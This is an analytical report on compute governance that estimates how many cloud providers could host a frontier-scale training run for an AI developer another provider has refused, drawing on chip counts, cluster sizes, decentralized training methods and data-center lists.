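# How many providers could host a frontier-scale training run for a customer another provider has refused

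## What a refused customer needs and who sells it

AI developers train large models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which several of the leading developers rent instead of buying. A provider is a firm that rents out AI chips, whether or not it owns the building that houses them. Providers can turn a developer away because they object to its plans or because a government tells them to. A refused customer is a developer that at least one provider has denied capacity or stopped serving.

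If a developer refused by one provider signs with another a month later, it loses some time and perhaps some money but still trains its model. The refusal prevents the training run only if every other host able to take the work also refuses or has no room. That almost never happens with a small run, which can go nearly anywhere. A frontier-scale run, about as large as those behind the strongest current models, is harder to place, so whether a refusal prevents it depends on the number of alternative hosts.

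### Chips, clusters and a common unit

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI requires, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines the layers above the chip. A node is a single computer, often with several accelerators inside. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work together on one task, and a data center is the facility that houses clusters and supplies what they need to run. One provider may own many clusters in different places, so its total chip count is a poor guide to the largest run it can host.

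A large training run needs fast links between chips because its nodes exchange a lot of data. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observed that developers prefer one large interconnected cluster to the same number of GPUs spread across several sites. A few months later, Heim and colleagues made the stronger claim that, with the technology of the time, training a large system required chips in one physical place. A refused customer therefore needs a block of accelerators on one fast network, available without interruption for the whole run.

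Accelerators differ in speed, so owners' fleets are usually compared in H100-equivalents, or H100e, named after Nvidia's H100 GPU. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns and who uses the world's AI chips, divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit figure. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, which makes a Trainium2 roughly two-thirds of an H100e. On that basis, the roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at an Amazon campus in Indiana amount to about 470,000 H100e.

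H100e measures theoretical speed. It leaves out memory, the network, how well a customer's software keeps the chips busy, and whether software written for one kind of chip runs well on another. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's stock-market prospectus describes the software that divides work among these chips as the product of "years of significant investment". A developer that has written everything for Nvidia GPUs cannot quickly move a training run to a TPU cluster, so it has fewer alternative providers than a count in H100e would suggest.

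### Owning, renting out and using

A training run can involve up to four firms: the owner of the data center, the owner of the chips, the provider that rents them out, and the developer that uses them. Sometimes one company fills all four roles. Google owns data centers and chips, trains its Gemini models on some of the chips, and rents others to outsiders. Other providers rent out capacity they get from someone else. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets part of its capacity from neoclouds (younger cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators), such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and rents it to its own customers. A developer that approaches both Microsoft and one of its neocloud suppliers may therefore be asking about the same chips. Counting owners instead of sellers avoids counting those chips twice.

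Legal ownership is less clear, because outside investors often hold part of a site. Epoch AI informally attributes chips to the company that controls them. That suits the question of refusal, since the company that controls access can accept or refuse a customer.

The gap between owning and using hardware is widest at OpenAI and Anthropic, which "own very little of the hardware they use", according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates, with 90 percent intervals, of the capacity that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

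| Developer | H100e in use (median) | 90 percent interval | Who owns the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mainly Amazon and Google; also SpaceX and CoreWeave from 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta, its parent |
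| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly SpaceX, its parent |

Each of these figures is a total across many sites, not the size of a single cluster. The totals also include the capacity used to answer users' requests, which took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

The last column shows who can become a refused customer. Google DeepMind's parent may deny it chips, but no outside provider can cut it off. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from outside providers, most of them large. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The industry calls companies like these hyperscalers.

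Anthropic's accounts suggest that a developer can grow large while owning little. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are competitors as well as suppliers, and could "prioritize their own compute needs". A customer can therefore lose capacity even if no provider objects to its conduct.

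Anthropic's response is a programme called Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini, partner firms secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them for $125.2 billion over five years. This reduces Anthropic's dependence on rivals, but other firms still run the sites, so Anthropic is not its own host as Google is.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

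In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require providers to check who their customers are and what they intend to do with the capacity. Banks have long used such know-your-customer checks to catch money laundering. The scheme would have applied only above a threshold of total computation, initially set around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Because providers bill by the chip-hour, they could estimate computation from their invoices without looking at a customer's code or data. They would warn customers who reached, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Once a customer passed the threshold, the provider would verify the company, its managers and its ultimate owners, report the customer if it matched a government profile of high risk, and cut it off if it had not completed the checks. Egan and Heim expected that large orders would rarely surprise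 providers, since chips were scarce and orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team anyway.

In March 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for providers. Providers would act as securers, protecting models from theft; as record keepers, storing data on how much each customer used; as verifiers, checking that customers' reports matched their actual use; and as enforcers, restricting or ending access. They judged closing a customer's account "highly feasible", and providers already did it. But blocking one particular model was impossible at the time unless the provider could see the customer's code or data.

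Both papers assume that few firms can supply computing at this scale. Egan and Heim wrote of "a small number of US compute providers" and named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples. Heim and colleagues relied on the same assumption when they considered a developer that splits a run among several providers so that each sees only a part that looks innocent. They reasoned that a new generation of models needs about ten times the computation of the last, so with a threshold just above current models, the developer would have to find more than ten capable providers, which they called "a formidable challenge".

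That argument about hiding does not apply to refusal, because a developer that one provider has openly turned away needs only one other host willing to take the whole run. Staying below a threshold everywhere requires more than ten hosts, so a market far too small for hiding can still be large enough for a refused customer. Heim and colleagues accordingly say that denial of access prevents a customer from developing a system "with that provider". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) likewise finds that the checks are straightforward for one provider but coordination is difficult, since a customer whom one provider denies can turn to others or to another country.

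The 2023 and 2024 papers proposed two ways to stop a refused customer from going to another provider. The first was a common legal rule. If the law obliges every American provider to refuse the same customer, the number of American providers hardly matters and the customer has to look abroad, which is why both papers put so much weight on international agreement. The United States took a step toward such a rule with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which would have required providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. The order gave no explicit power to make a provider stop such a run, and a new administration revoked it in January 2025. The second proposal was for providers to share information about suspicious customers. Egan and Heim saw that antitrust law might forbid competitors from doing this and asked the government for guidance.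 A private agreement among competitors to refuse the same developer would presumably raise a more serious antitrust problem.

Critics have since raised other objections to the proposals. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that customer checks conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues had already pointed out that their scheme concerns a handful of companies, while privacy law mostly protects individuals. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control through the cloud partly obsolete. This is a serious objection to controlling the use of finished models, which can run on widely owned hardware. It is much weaker against refusing to host the training of a new frontier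 model, which still needs a very large cluster.

The assumption that there are few providers has held up less well. In 2026 Anthropic began renting compute from CoreWeave and SpaceX, neither of which was among the five firms that Egan and Heim named in 2023. SpaceX is the more telling case because it shows that a company outside the rental market can enter it. Its chips had served its own AI developer before it decided to rent some of them to customers including Anthropic and Google.

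### Four questions for each owner

Whether a refusal would hold comes down to going through the owners of accelerators one at a time and asking of each:

1. Is its cluster large enough? What counts is the number of accelerators on one fast network, and a large fleet spread over many small sites fails.
2. Does it rent to outsiders? Some of the largest owners keep their chips for themselves. When Epoch AI described the market in early 2026, Meta had an enormous fleet and no cloud division. National laboratories own large GPU clusters too, and use them for science.
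3. Does it have a block free? Many large sites have an anchor tenant, a customer that has contracted for most or all of the capacity. Amazon's Indiana campus is large and Amazon rents to outsiders, but Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its sole or main user.
4. Would it accept this customer? This is the only one of the four whose answer depends on who is asking, and a provider may take one refused developer and turn away another.

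An owner is an alternative host only if it has a large enough cluster, rents to outsiders, has a block free in time and would sign a contract with the refused customer. Published counts tend to cover size or ownership, probably because buildings, power supplies and chip sales leave traces that outsiders can find, while contracts and sales decisions are private. Suppose twenty owners have a cluster of the right size, ten of them rent to outsiders, two of those ten have a block free in time, and one of those two would sign. An observer who counted only by size would report twenty alternatives and conclude that the refusal was pointless, even though the developer's plan depended on one firm's decision.

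Multiplying a few percentages together should not replace the owner-by-owner check, because the answers are likely to depend on one another. A provider with an empty hall and debts to service has more reason to accept an awkward customer than one with a waiting list, so the owners with room may also be the more willing ones. Multiplying averages would then give too low a figure. A count of existing hosts also leaves out some routes. A developer can wait for a new site, or lease capacity in sites that partners build for it, as Anthropic has begun to do. These routes take time, and the refusal may have been meant only to cause a delay.

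Losing a host matters more when few remain. Losing the only host stops the run, whereas going from twenty hosts to ten changes the price the developer pays and perhaps when the run starts. When the list is short, finding out whether the last plausible host would really sign is more useful than refining the count of large clusters in the world.

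## How large a cluster the run needs

Whether an owner's cluster is large enough depends on how much computation the training takes and how long the developer can wait for it to finish, so the count of possible hosts starts with those two figures.

### From operations to chips

A single division gives the number of chips:

> chips needed = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training)

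An operation here is one addition or multiplication. The share of peak is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for someone to replace a failed part.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that peak, a reasonable planning figure for a well-run cluster, one H100 completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 32,000 H100s, and a run of 5 × 10^26 needs about 160,000.

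Training at lower precision reduces the number of chips needed. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so a run that uses 8-bit numbers throughout could need only 16,000 or 80,000 chips. The saving is often smaller, because chips that compute faster spend more of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes that 8-bit training at a large site reaches 30 percent of peak speed, which means the 10^26 run needs about 22,000 H100s.

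With newer chips, the run needs fewer chips but the same number of H100e. A GPU of Nvidia's Blackwell generation has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so 13,000 of them can replace 32,000 H100s. The gain may be somewhat larger in practice. Nvidia reports that its 72-GPU Blackwell racks train three times as fast as the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, though this is the vendor's own comparison.

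A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. A run of 180 days needs half as many chips as a run of 90. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, presumably because better chips and methods arrive before they finish. At nine months and 16-bit precision, 10^26 operations need only about 11,000 H100s. So a refused customer who can find only a small cluster may still be able to finish the run, but months late.

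### What the leading models used

Developers seldom publish these totals. Where it can, Epoch AI estimates them from the hardware and training time, or from the size of the model and its training data. Otherwise it infers them from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose totals it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and any chip count based on such an estimate will be off by the same factor.

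Epoch AI's table runs only to mid-2025. For the following year, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about twice as many, based on a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. The chip counts below apply the formula to these totals, assuming 90 days and 40 percent of peak in every case. They show what an equally large run would need, not what the developers used.

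| Model | Estimated operations | H100s at 16-bit | H100s at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 21,000 | 10,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 48,000 | 24,000 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 148,000 | 74,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 10^27 | 320,000 | 160,000 |

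Statements about OpenAI's hardware roughly fit the last row. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number of Blackwell chips. The article's text applies the number to racks of 72 GPUs, which must be a slip, since 7.2 million such GPUs would exceed Epoch AI's count of the world's total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A hundred thousand Blackwell GPUs equal about 250,000 H100e. At 40 percent of peak, they would complete 10^27 operations in about 58 days at 8-bit precision or 116 days at 16-bit.

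### The final run and the rest of the research

These totals cover only the run that produces the finished model. Developers also need computing capacity for earlier experiments on data, model designs and training methods. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 but probably spent more on developing it, including experiments, because the company's research computing budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

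Developers regard the experiments as necessary. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes them as a condition for betting on a long and expensive run. But most experiments are smaller than the final run, and many can run at the same time on separate clusters. A refused customer that keeps its other providers can leave the experiments where they are and look for a new host only for the final run. If it loses all its capacity at once, one large host for three months will not be enough, because the experiments will need capacity too.

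Reinforcement learning has changed the kind of cluster that developers need. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model toward the better ones. Generating the attempts is much like answering users. As Epoch AI explains, memory speed limits this work more than arithmetic speed does, so generation takes more GPU-hours than adjustment. The chips therefore reach a smaller share of their peak arithmetic speed, and a formula that assumes 40 percent underestimates how many are needed.

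The chips that generate attempts, however, can be far from the chips that adjust the model. Developers let the generators use a version of the model that is often two to five steps out of date, and send them new weights (the numbers that make up the model) in the background. The start-up Prime Intellect did this over the internet for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 nodes took part, and generation used four times as much computation as training. A refused customer could rent generating capacity in small blocks from several providers and keep the fast cluster for the adjustments.

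Spreading generation across sites helps less at frontier scale than it seems to. Each site must hold the whole current model, which for the largest models presumably takes whole racks rather than single servers. Reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model, and pretraining still needs a large cluster. Prime Intellect itself ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one centralised cluster.

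### What the chips exchange

A single H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and a frontier model does not fit on one chip. Developers therefore divide both the model and the data among many chips, which have to exchange results. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this with more than 100,000 GPUs.

Chips exchange the most data within a layer, one of a model's successive stages of calculation. Several chips each compute part of the layer and must combine the parts before any of them can continue. Meta keeps this traffic within a zone, a section of one building. Different zones can hold different groups of layers, and each group passes its output to the next, which takes less bandwidth. Meta also runs copies of the whole arrangement in parallel on different data. After each step, the copies average their gradients, the corrections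 each has calculated for the weights, so that they all continue from the same model. This averaging tolerates slower links best, because chips can send one layer's gradients while still computing the next layer's. It is the only exchange that Meta sends between buildings.

Hardware follows the same order. The fastest links join the eight GPUs in a standard H100 server or the 72 in a Blackwell rack. Layers of switches connect the racks within a building, and fiber connects the buildings. In Meta's network, the links between buildings can carry between an eighth and a third of the traffic that the GPUs could send at full speed. Only 11.3 percent of all traffic crosses between buildings, and 99 percent of those messages take no more than about 85 millionths of a second.

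A run that needs 30,000 GPUs cannot use 30,000 spread across ten cities, because scattered GPUs have no path for the other 89 percent. Even if each group of GPUs could hold a full copy of the model, the averaging alone would take too long over an ordinary connection. Epoch AI calculated this for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights and about 235,000 training steps. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Over a business connection of 100 gigabits per second, each exchange would take seven minutes, which adds up to more than three years of communication over the whole run.

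Larger clusters are harder to keep running because in ordinary training one failed chip can stop all the others. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) simulated a cluster in which each chip fails once a year. With 150,000 chips, a chip failed every three and a half minutes, and the cluster did useful work 72 percent of the time, or 88 percent if the software could continue without the failed part. With 1.2 million chips, these figures fell to 27 and 58 percent. An owner without the software and staff to handle constant failures will not reach 40 percent of peak, however many chips it has.

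Adding chips also helps only up to a point, because each added chip increases the data that must move. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for an efficient three-month run at about 2 × 10^28 operations. That is about 20 times the total for GPT-6 Astra, so the limit does not yet constrain training runs.

### Joining sites with dedicated fiber

If no single host is large enough, a refused customer might try to combine several. Large companies already train models across several of their own sites. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, then Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. Li and colleagues describe the links used for Llama 4 as being at the shorter and faster end of Meta's cross-building links. Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't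 a policy nightmare — yet*, though the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. The same article cites the analyst Dylan Patel, who says Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. SemiAnalysis, the research firm Patel founded, expects that Google could link its campuses in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train one model.

Longer distances look feasible too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber, and judges it technically possible. Meta tested the effects of distance with up to 500 kilometers of spooled fiber, and simulated larger systems. In this work, dividing the training to suit the links made it up to 65 percent faster than it was with Meta's production settings. So the links do not rule out a run over hundreds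 of kilometers, but a developer that keeps its existing setup may lose a good deal of speed.

Each of these networks belongs to one company, or to partners that planned it together. A refused customer would have to persuade two or more competing providers to connect their clusters by dedicated fiber, use compatible chips and software, and keep the clusters synchronized for months. Any one provider could end the run by withdrawing, so splitting this kind of training among providers leaves the customer more exposed to refusal than using a single large host would.

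### Joining sites that communicate rarely

A second approach reduces the communication itself. In DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps, often a hundred or more. It then works out how far its weights have moved since the last exchange. A coordinator averages these movements over all sites:

> average change = (1/M) × sum over the M sites of (old weights − new weights at that site)

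The coordinator treats the average as one large gradient, takes a step with it, and sends the updated weights back. With 100 steps between exchanges, the sites communicate a hundredth as often. They can also round each number to 4 bits instead of 32. For the DeepSeek-size model above, on the same 100-gigabit connection, these two changes cut total communication time from three years to about a day and a half. A later version sends the model in fragments while training continues, which avoids most of the remaining delay.

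The quality of the fiber hardly matters at that point. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over a 1,000-kilometer link. Sending only five bits per number and letting the link fail in 2 percent of exchanges each caused a loss of less than 1 percent. The model had only 22,000 weights, so this is only weak evidence about a frontier-scale run.

DiLoCo uses chips less efficiently than training at a single site, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation gives a factor of about 1.15 for two sites, 1.3 for four and six for 10,000. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, which needs 160,000 H100s in one place, would then need about 210,000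 across four hosts or 240,000 across eight, with each of the eight supplying 30,000.

More recent results are more favourable. Douillard and colleagues let each site proceed at its own speed, so the coordinator does not wait for the slowest. With eight groups of chips, models of up to 9 billion weights matched those trained in the ordinary way. In the simulation of 1.2 million chips with failures, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time, against 58 percent for ordinary training that can drop failed parts. It also worked with two kinds of Google chip in one run, although some groups ran 18 percent slower than others. In another test, extra groups, up to four times the base number, joined and left during the run and shortened training by 38 percent.

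For a refused customer, the most useful property may be that the run survives the loss of a site. If one of eight hosts withdraws, the run continues on the other seven with an eighth less capacity. But every host holds a complete copy of the model, so someone could steal it from any of the eight.

The evidence comes from much smaller runs. The longest of the Google tests, a model with 5 billion weights, took about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly one thirty-thousandth of the total for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used thousands of real chips and only simulated the millions. Public runs over the internet have gone somewhat further:

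- Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, took 6 × 10^22 operations. The nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging updates. The model scored about as well as an ordinarily trained one with similar computation.
- The largest such runs reached about 6 × 10^23 operations by the end of 2025, around a thousandth of Grok 4.
- Templar, then the largest active network, had about one three-hundredth of the speed of a frontier data center.

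Epoch AI thinks that a frontier-scale run over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that volunteers and small firms can gather enough chips this decade. That doubt does not apply to a well-funded developer renting from a handful of large providers, because it would have plenty of chips and good connections. It would lack only proof that the method works at a thousand or more times the scale of published runs of this kind. Since no published frontier model has been trained this way, a count of hosts should start with providers that could hold the whole run in a single cluster. If that count is zero or one, combinations of four to eight mid-sized hosts should be assessed separately.

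### Three cluster sizes to count

The useful cluster sizes to distinguish are 10,000, 30,000 and 150,000 H100e on one network. The table shows how many operations each can complete at 40 percent of peak.

| Cluster | 90 days, 16-bit | 90 days, 8-bit | Nine months, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 30,000 H100e | 9 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^26 |
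| 150,000 H100e | 4.7 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^27 |

With 10,000 H100e, a developer can train a model as large as GPT-4 in about two months at 16-bit precision. It can also run serious experiments or apply reinforcement learning to an existing model, but it can't train a model at the current frontier, because a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about four years even at 8-bit precision.

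A cluster of 30,000 H100e can complete about 10^26 operations in three months. Grok-3 was the first model to pass that mark, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. With 8-bit arithmetic, the cluster could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in eight months, close to the longest run that makes economic sense. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take 16 months. A frontier developer refused by another provider could therefore still train on a cluster this size, but with a long delay. A developer one step behind the frontier may not be held back at all.

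Only the largest size, 150,000 H100e, supports a run at today's frontier on a normal schedule. A cluster of that size can match the training compute of Grok 4 in a little over three months at 16-bit precision, and that of GPT-6 Astra in about the same time at 8-bit. If a refusal is meant to stop a new leading model, the relevant hosts are the providers with a cluster this large.

The top threshold will soon be too low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training computation grows fivefold a year. Longer runs account for a factor of about 1.4, and more chips, faster chips and lower precision account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI's next models, which would be about a million H100e if they are Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected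 that the largest run of late 2027 could use 2.5 million H100e. Anyone repeating the count at the end of 2027 should raise the top threshold to at least 500,000 H100e.

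## Counting the clusters that are large enough and the owners that rent them out

Epoch AI publishes a table of the largest AI data centers it can find. For each site, it lists the computing capacity at successive dates, the owner of the chips and, where known, the developers that use them. The table is the best starting point for counting hosts, although it needs some cleaning and covers only part of the world's capacity.

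A site in this data is one or more buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, that run AI chips and share a hardware owner or facility operator. Epoch AI seldom knows how many chips a site holds, so it estimates the site's electrical capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then multiplies that by the computing speed per watt of the chips the owner mostly buys. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, has disclosed the chips at its two Colossus sites, so those estimates are more reliable.

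One row in the table, named "TEST for cooling quantities", has the same dates and capacities as Google Omaha. Without it, the table has 56 sites. The observations stop around the end of May 2026, and everything later is a projection. For six of the largest sites, estimates from late November replace the older figures. For the rest, the lists below use the latest entry dated no later than December 5, 2026, and an asterisk marks a projection.

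### Sites of 150,000 H100e or more

| Owner of the chips | Sites (thousands of H100e) | Users that Epoch AI names |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 (1,475), Colossus 1 (280) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Oracle | Stargate Abilene (1,019) | OpenAI |
| Amazon | New Carlisle (818), Madison (510*), Ridgeland (170) | Anthropic |
| Meta | Prometheus (770), Temple (210*), Jeffersonville (200*), Rosemount (200*), Kuna (170*) | Meta |
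| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta (769), Fairwater Wisconsin (450), Goodyear (210), Project Osmium (150) | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Google | Pryor North (637), Goodnight (250*), Columbus (220), New Albany (210), Fort Wayne (180*), Council Bluffs East (160*), Mesa (150*) | None named |
| Fluidstack | Lake Mariner (270*) | Anthropic, G42 |
| CoreWeave | Denton (250*), Helios (160*) | Microsoft, at Helios |
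| G42 | Stargate UAE (250*) | OpenAI |
| Not named | DayOne Nusajaya (490*), QTS Cedar Rapids (size unclear*) | None named |

Of the 28 sites in the table, 16 had passed 150,000 H100e on observed figures. These include Madison, Temple and Nusajaya, where the asterisk refers only to a later expansion. The other 12 depend on projections.

The projections are only partly reliable. Six of them can be checked against Epoch AI's November estimates. New Carlisle, Abilene, Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta all had roughly the projected capacity or more. Meta's Prometheus was projected to have a million H100e in October but had 770,000 at the end of November. QTS Cedar Rapids was projected to reach 990,000 in mid-November, but it is not among the five largest sites that Epoch AI listed on November 27, the fifth of which had 637,000. Some of the other projected sites are probably late as well.

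Even the observed capacities are rough estimates. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for record-setting sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure 80 percent of the time, and its opening dates to be within three months. For other sites, it uses a factor of 1.5 and a margin of six months. A site listed at 210,000 H100e could therefore hold only 140,000, and seven of the 16 observed sites could fall below the threshold. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, listed at 130,000, could instead be above it.

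The list of owners is much more reliable than the list of sites. SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google each have at least one site with 637,000 H100e or more, over four times the threshold, so no plausible error in the estimates would remove any of them. All six would also pass a threshold of 500,000 H100e, the level needed for a count at the end of 2027. CoreWeave, Fluidstack and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, are less certain because none of them had an observed site of 150,000 H100e by the end of May. Each belongs on the list only if a projection held.

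### Smaller sites

Another 18 sites in the table have between 30,000 and 150,000 H100e.

| Owner of the chips | Sites (thousands of H100e) |
|---|---|
| Google | Omaha (140), Lincoln (130), Red Oak (130*), The Dalles (110), Kansas City East (100*), Storey County (89), Lancaster (87), Midlothian (87*), Papillion (80) |
| Alibaba | Zhangbei (130) |
| Oracle | Batam (84) |
| CoreWeave | Marble (79) |
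| Microsoft | SAT40 (65), SAT14 (45) |
| Nscale | Sines (32) |
| Not named | STACK NVA02 (61), Stream Phoenix (46), Vantage TX1 (39) |

That brings the number of sites with at least 30,000 H100e to 46, or 37 excluding those that reach this size only in projections. The remaining ten sites in the table had no chips running yet.

Lowering the threshold to 10,000 H100e adds no sites, because the table has no operating site between 10,000 and 30,000. This gap results from how Epoch AI selects sites. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that the dataset generally includes a site only if it will reach about 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower minimum outside the United States. A cluster of 10,000 H100e needs roughly 10 megawatts, so the dataset omits most clusters of that size.

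Other lists fill part of the gap. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks Nvidia GPUs by owner or operator up to July 1, 2026, mainly from public disclosures. It includes several clusters that Epoch AI's table lacks:

- Tesla's Cortex has about 66,000 H100e.
- The French AI developer Mistral has 13,800 GPUs of the latest Blackwell type, or about 34,000 H100e.
- Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 Blackwell GPUs in Munich, or about 25,000 H100e.
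- Voltage Park, a neocloud, has 24,000 Hopper GPUs, and Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 23,500.
- SoftBank in Japan and Naver Cloud in South Korea have 4,000 Blackwell GPUs each, or about 10,000 H100e.

With the ten named owners in Epoch AI's table that had an operating site by the end of May, this makes 12 owners at 30,000 H100e and 17 at 10,000. The count of 17 is certainly far too low. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an older database of more than 500 clusters and supercomputers of all sizes, which covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity in March 2025. Nobody has a usable list of hosts for a run that needs 10,000 H100e, but a customer refused by one provider would very likely have alternatives.

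### Ranking by power and by share of the world's chips

News reports often rank data centers by electrical power. The table lists the five largest by IT power (the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling) in the snapshot Epoch AI published on November 30, 2026.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
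| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity because chips differ in efficiency. New Carlisle, the Indiana campus where Amazon installed its Trainium2 chips, has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. Google's Pryor site, by contrast, ranked fifth by computing capacity on November 27 but was not among the five largest by power, so it had less than 473 megawatts and at least 1,350 H100e per megawatt.

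The ranking also changes quickly. On November 6, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. By the end of the month, its estimate for Colossus 2 had risen by 300 megawatts, and Prometheus had moved into the top five. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so the order of sites with similar estimates is unreliable. The largest planned sites are Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin at 2,263 megawatts, New Carlisle at 1,925, Oracle's Stargate New Mexico at 1,750, Meta's Hyperion at 1,632 and Colossus 2 at 1,531. All five belong to owners that already pass the highest threshold.

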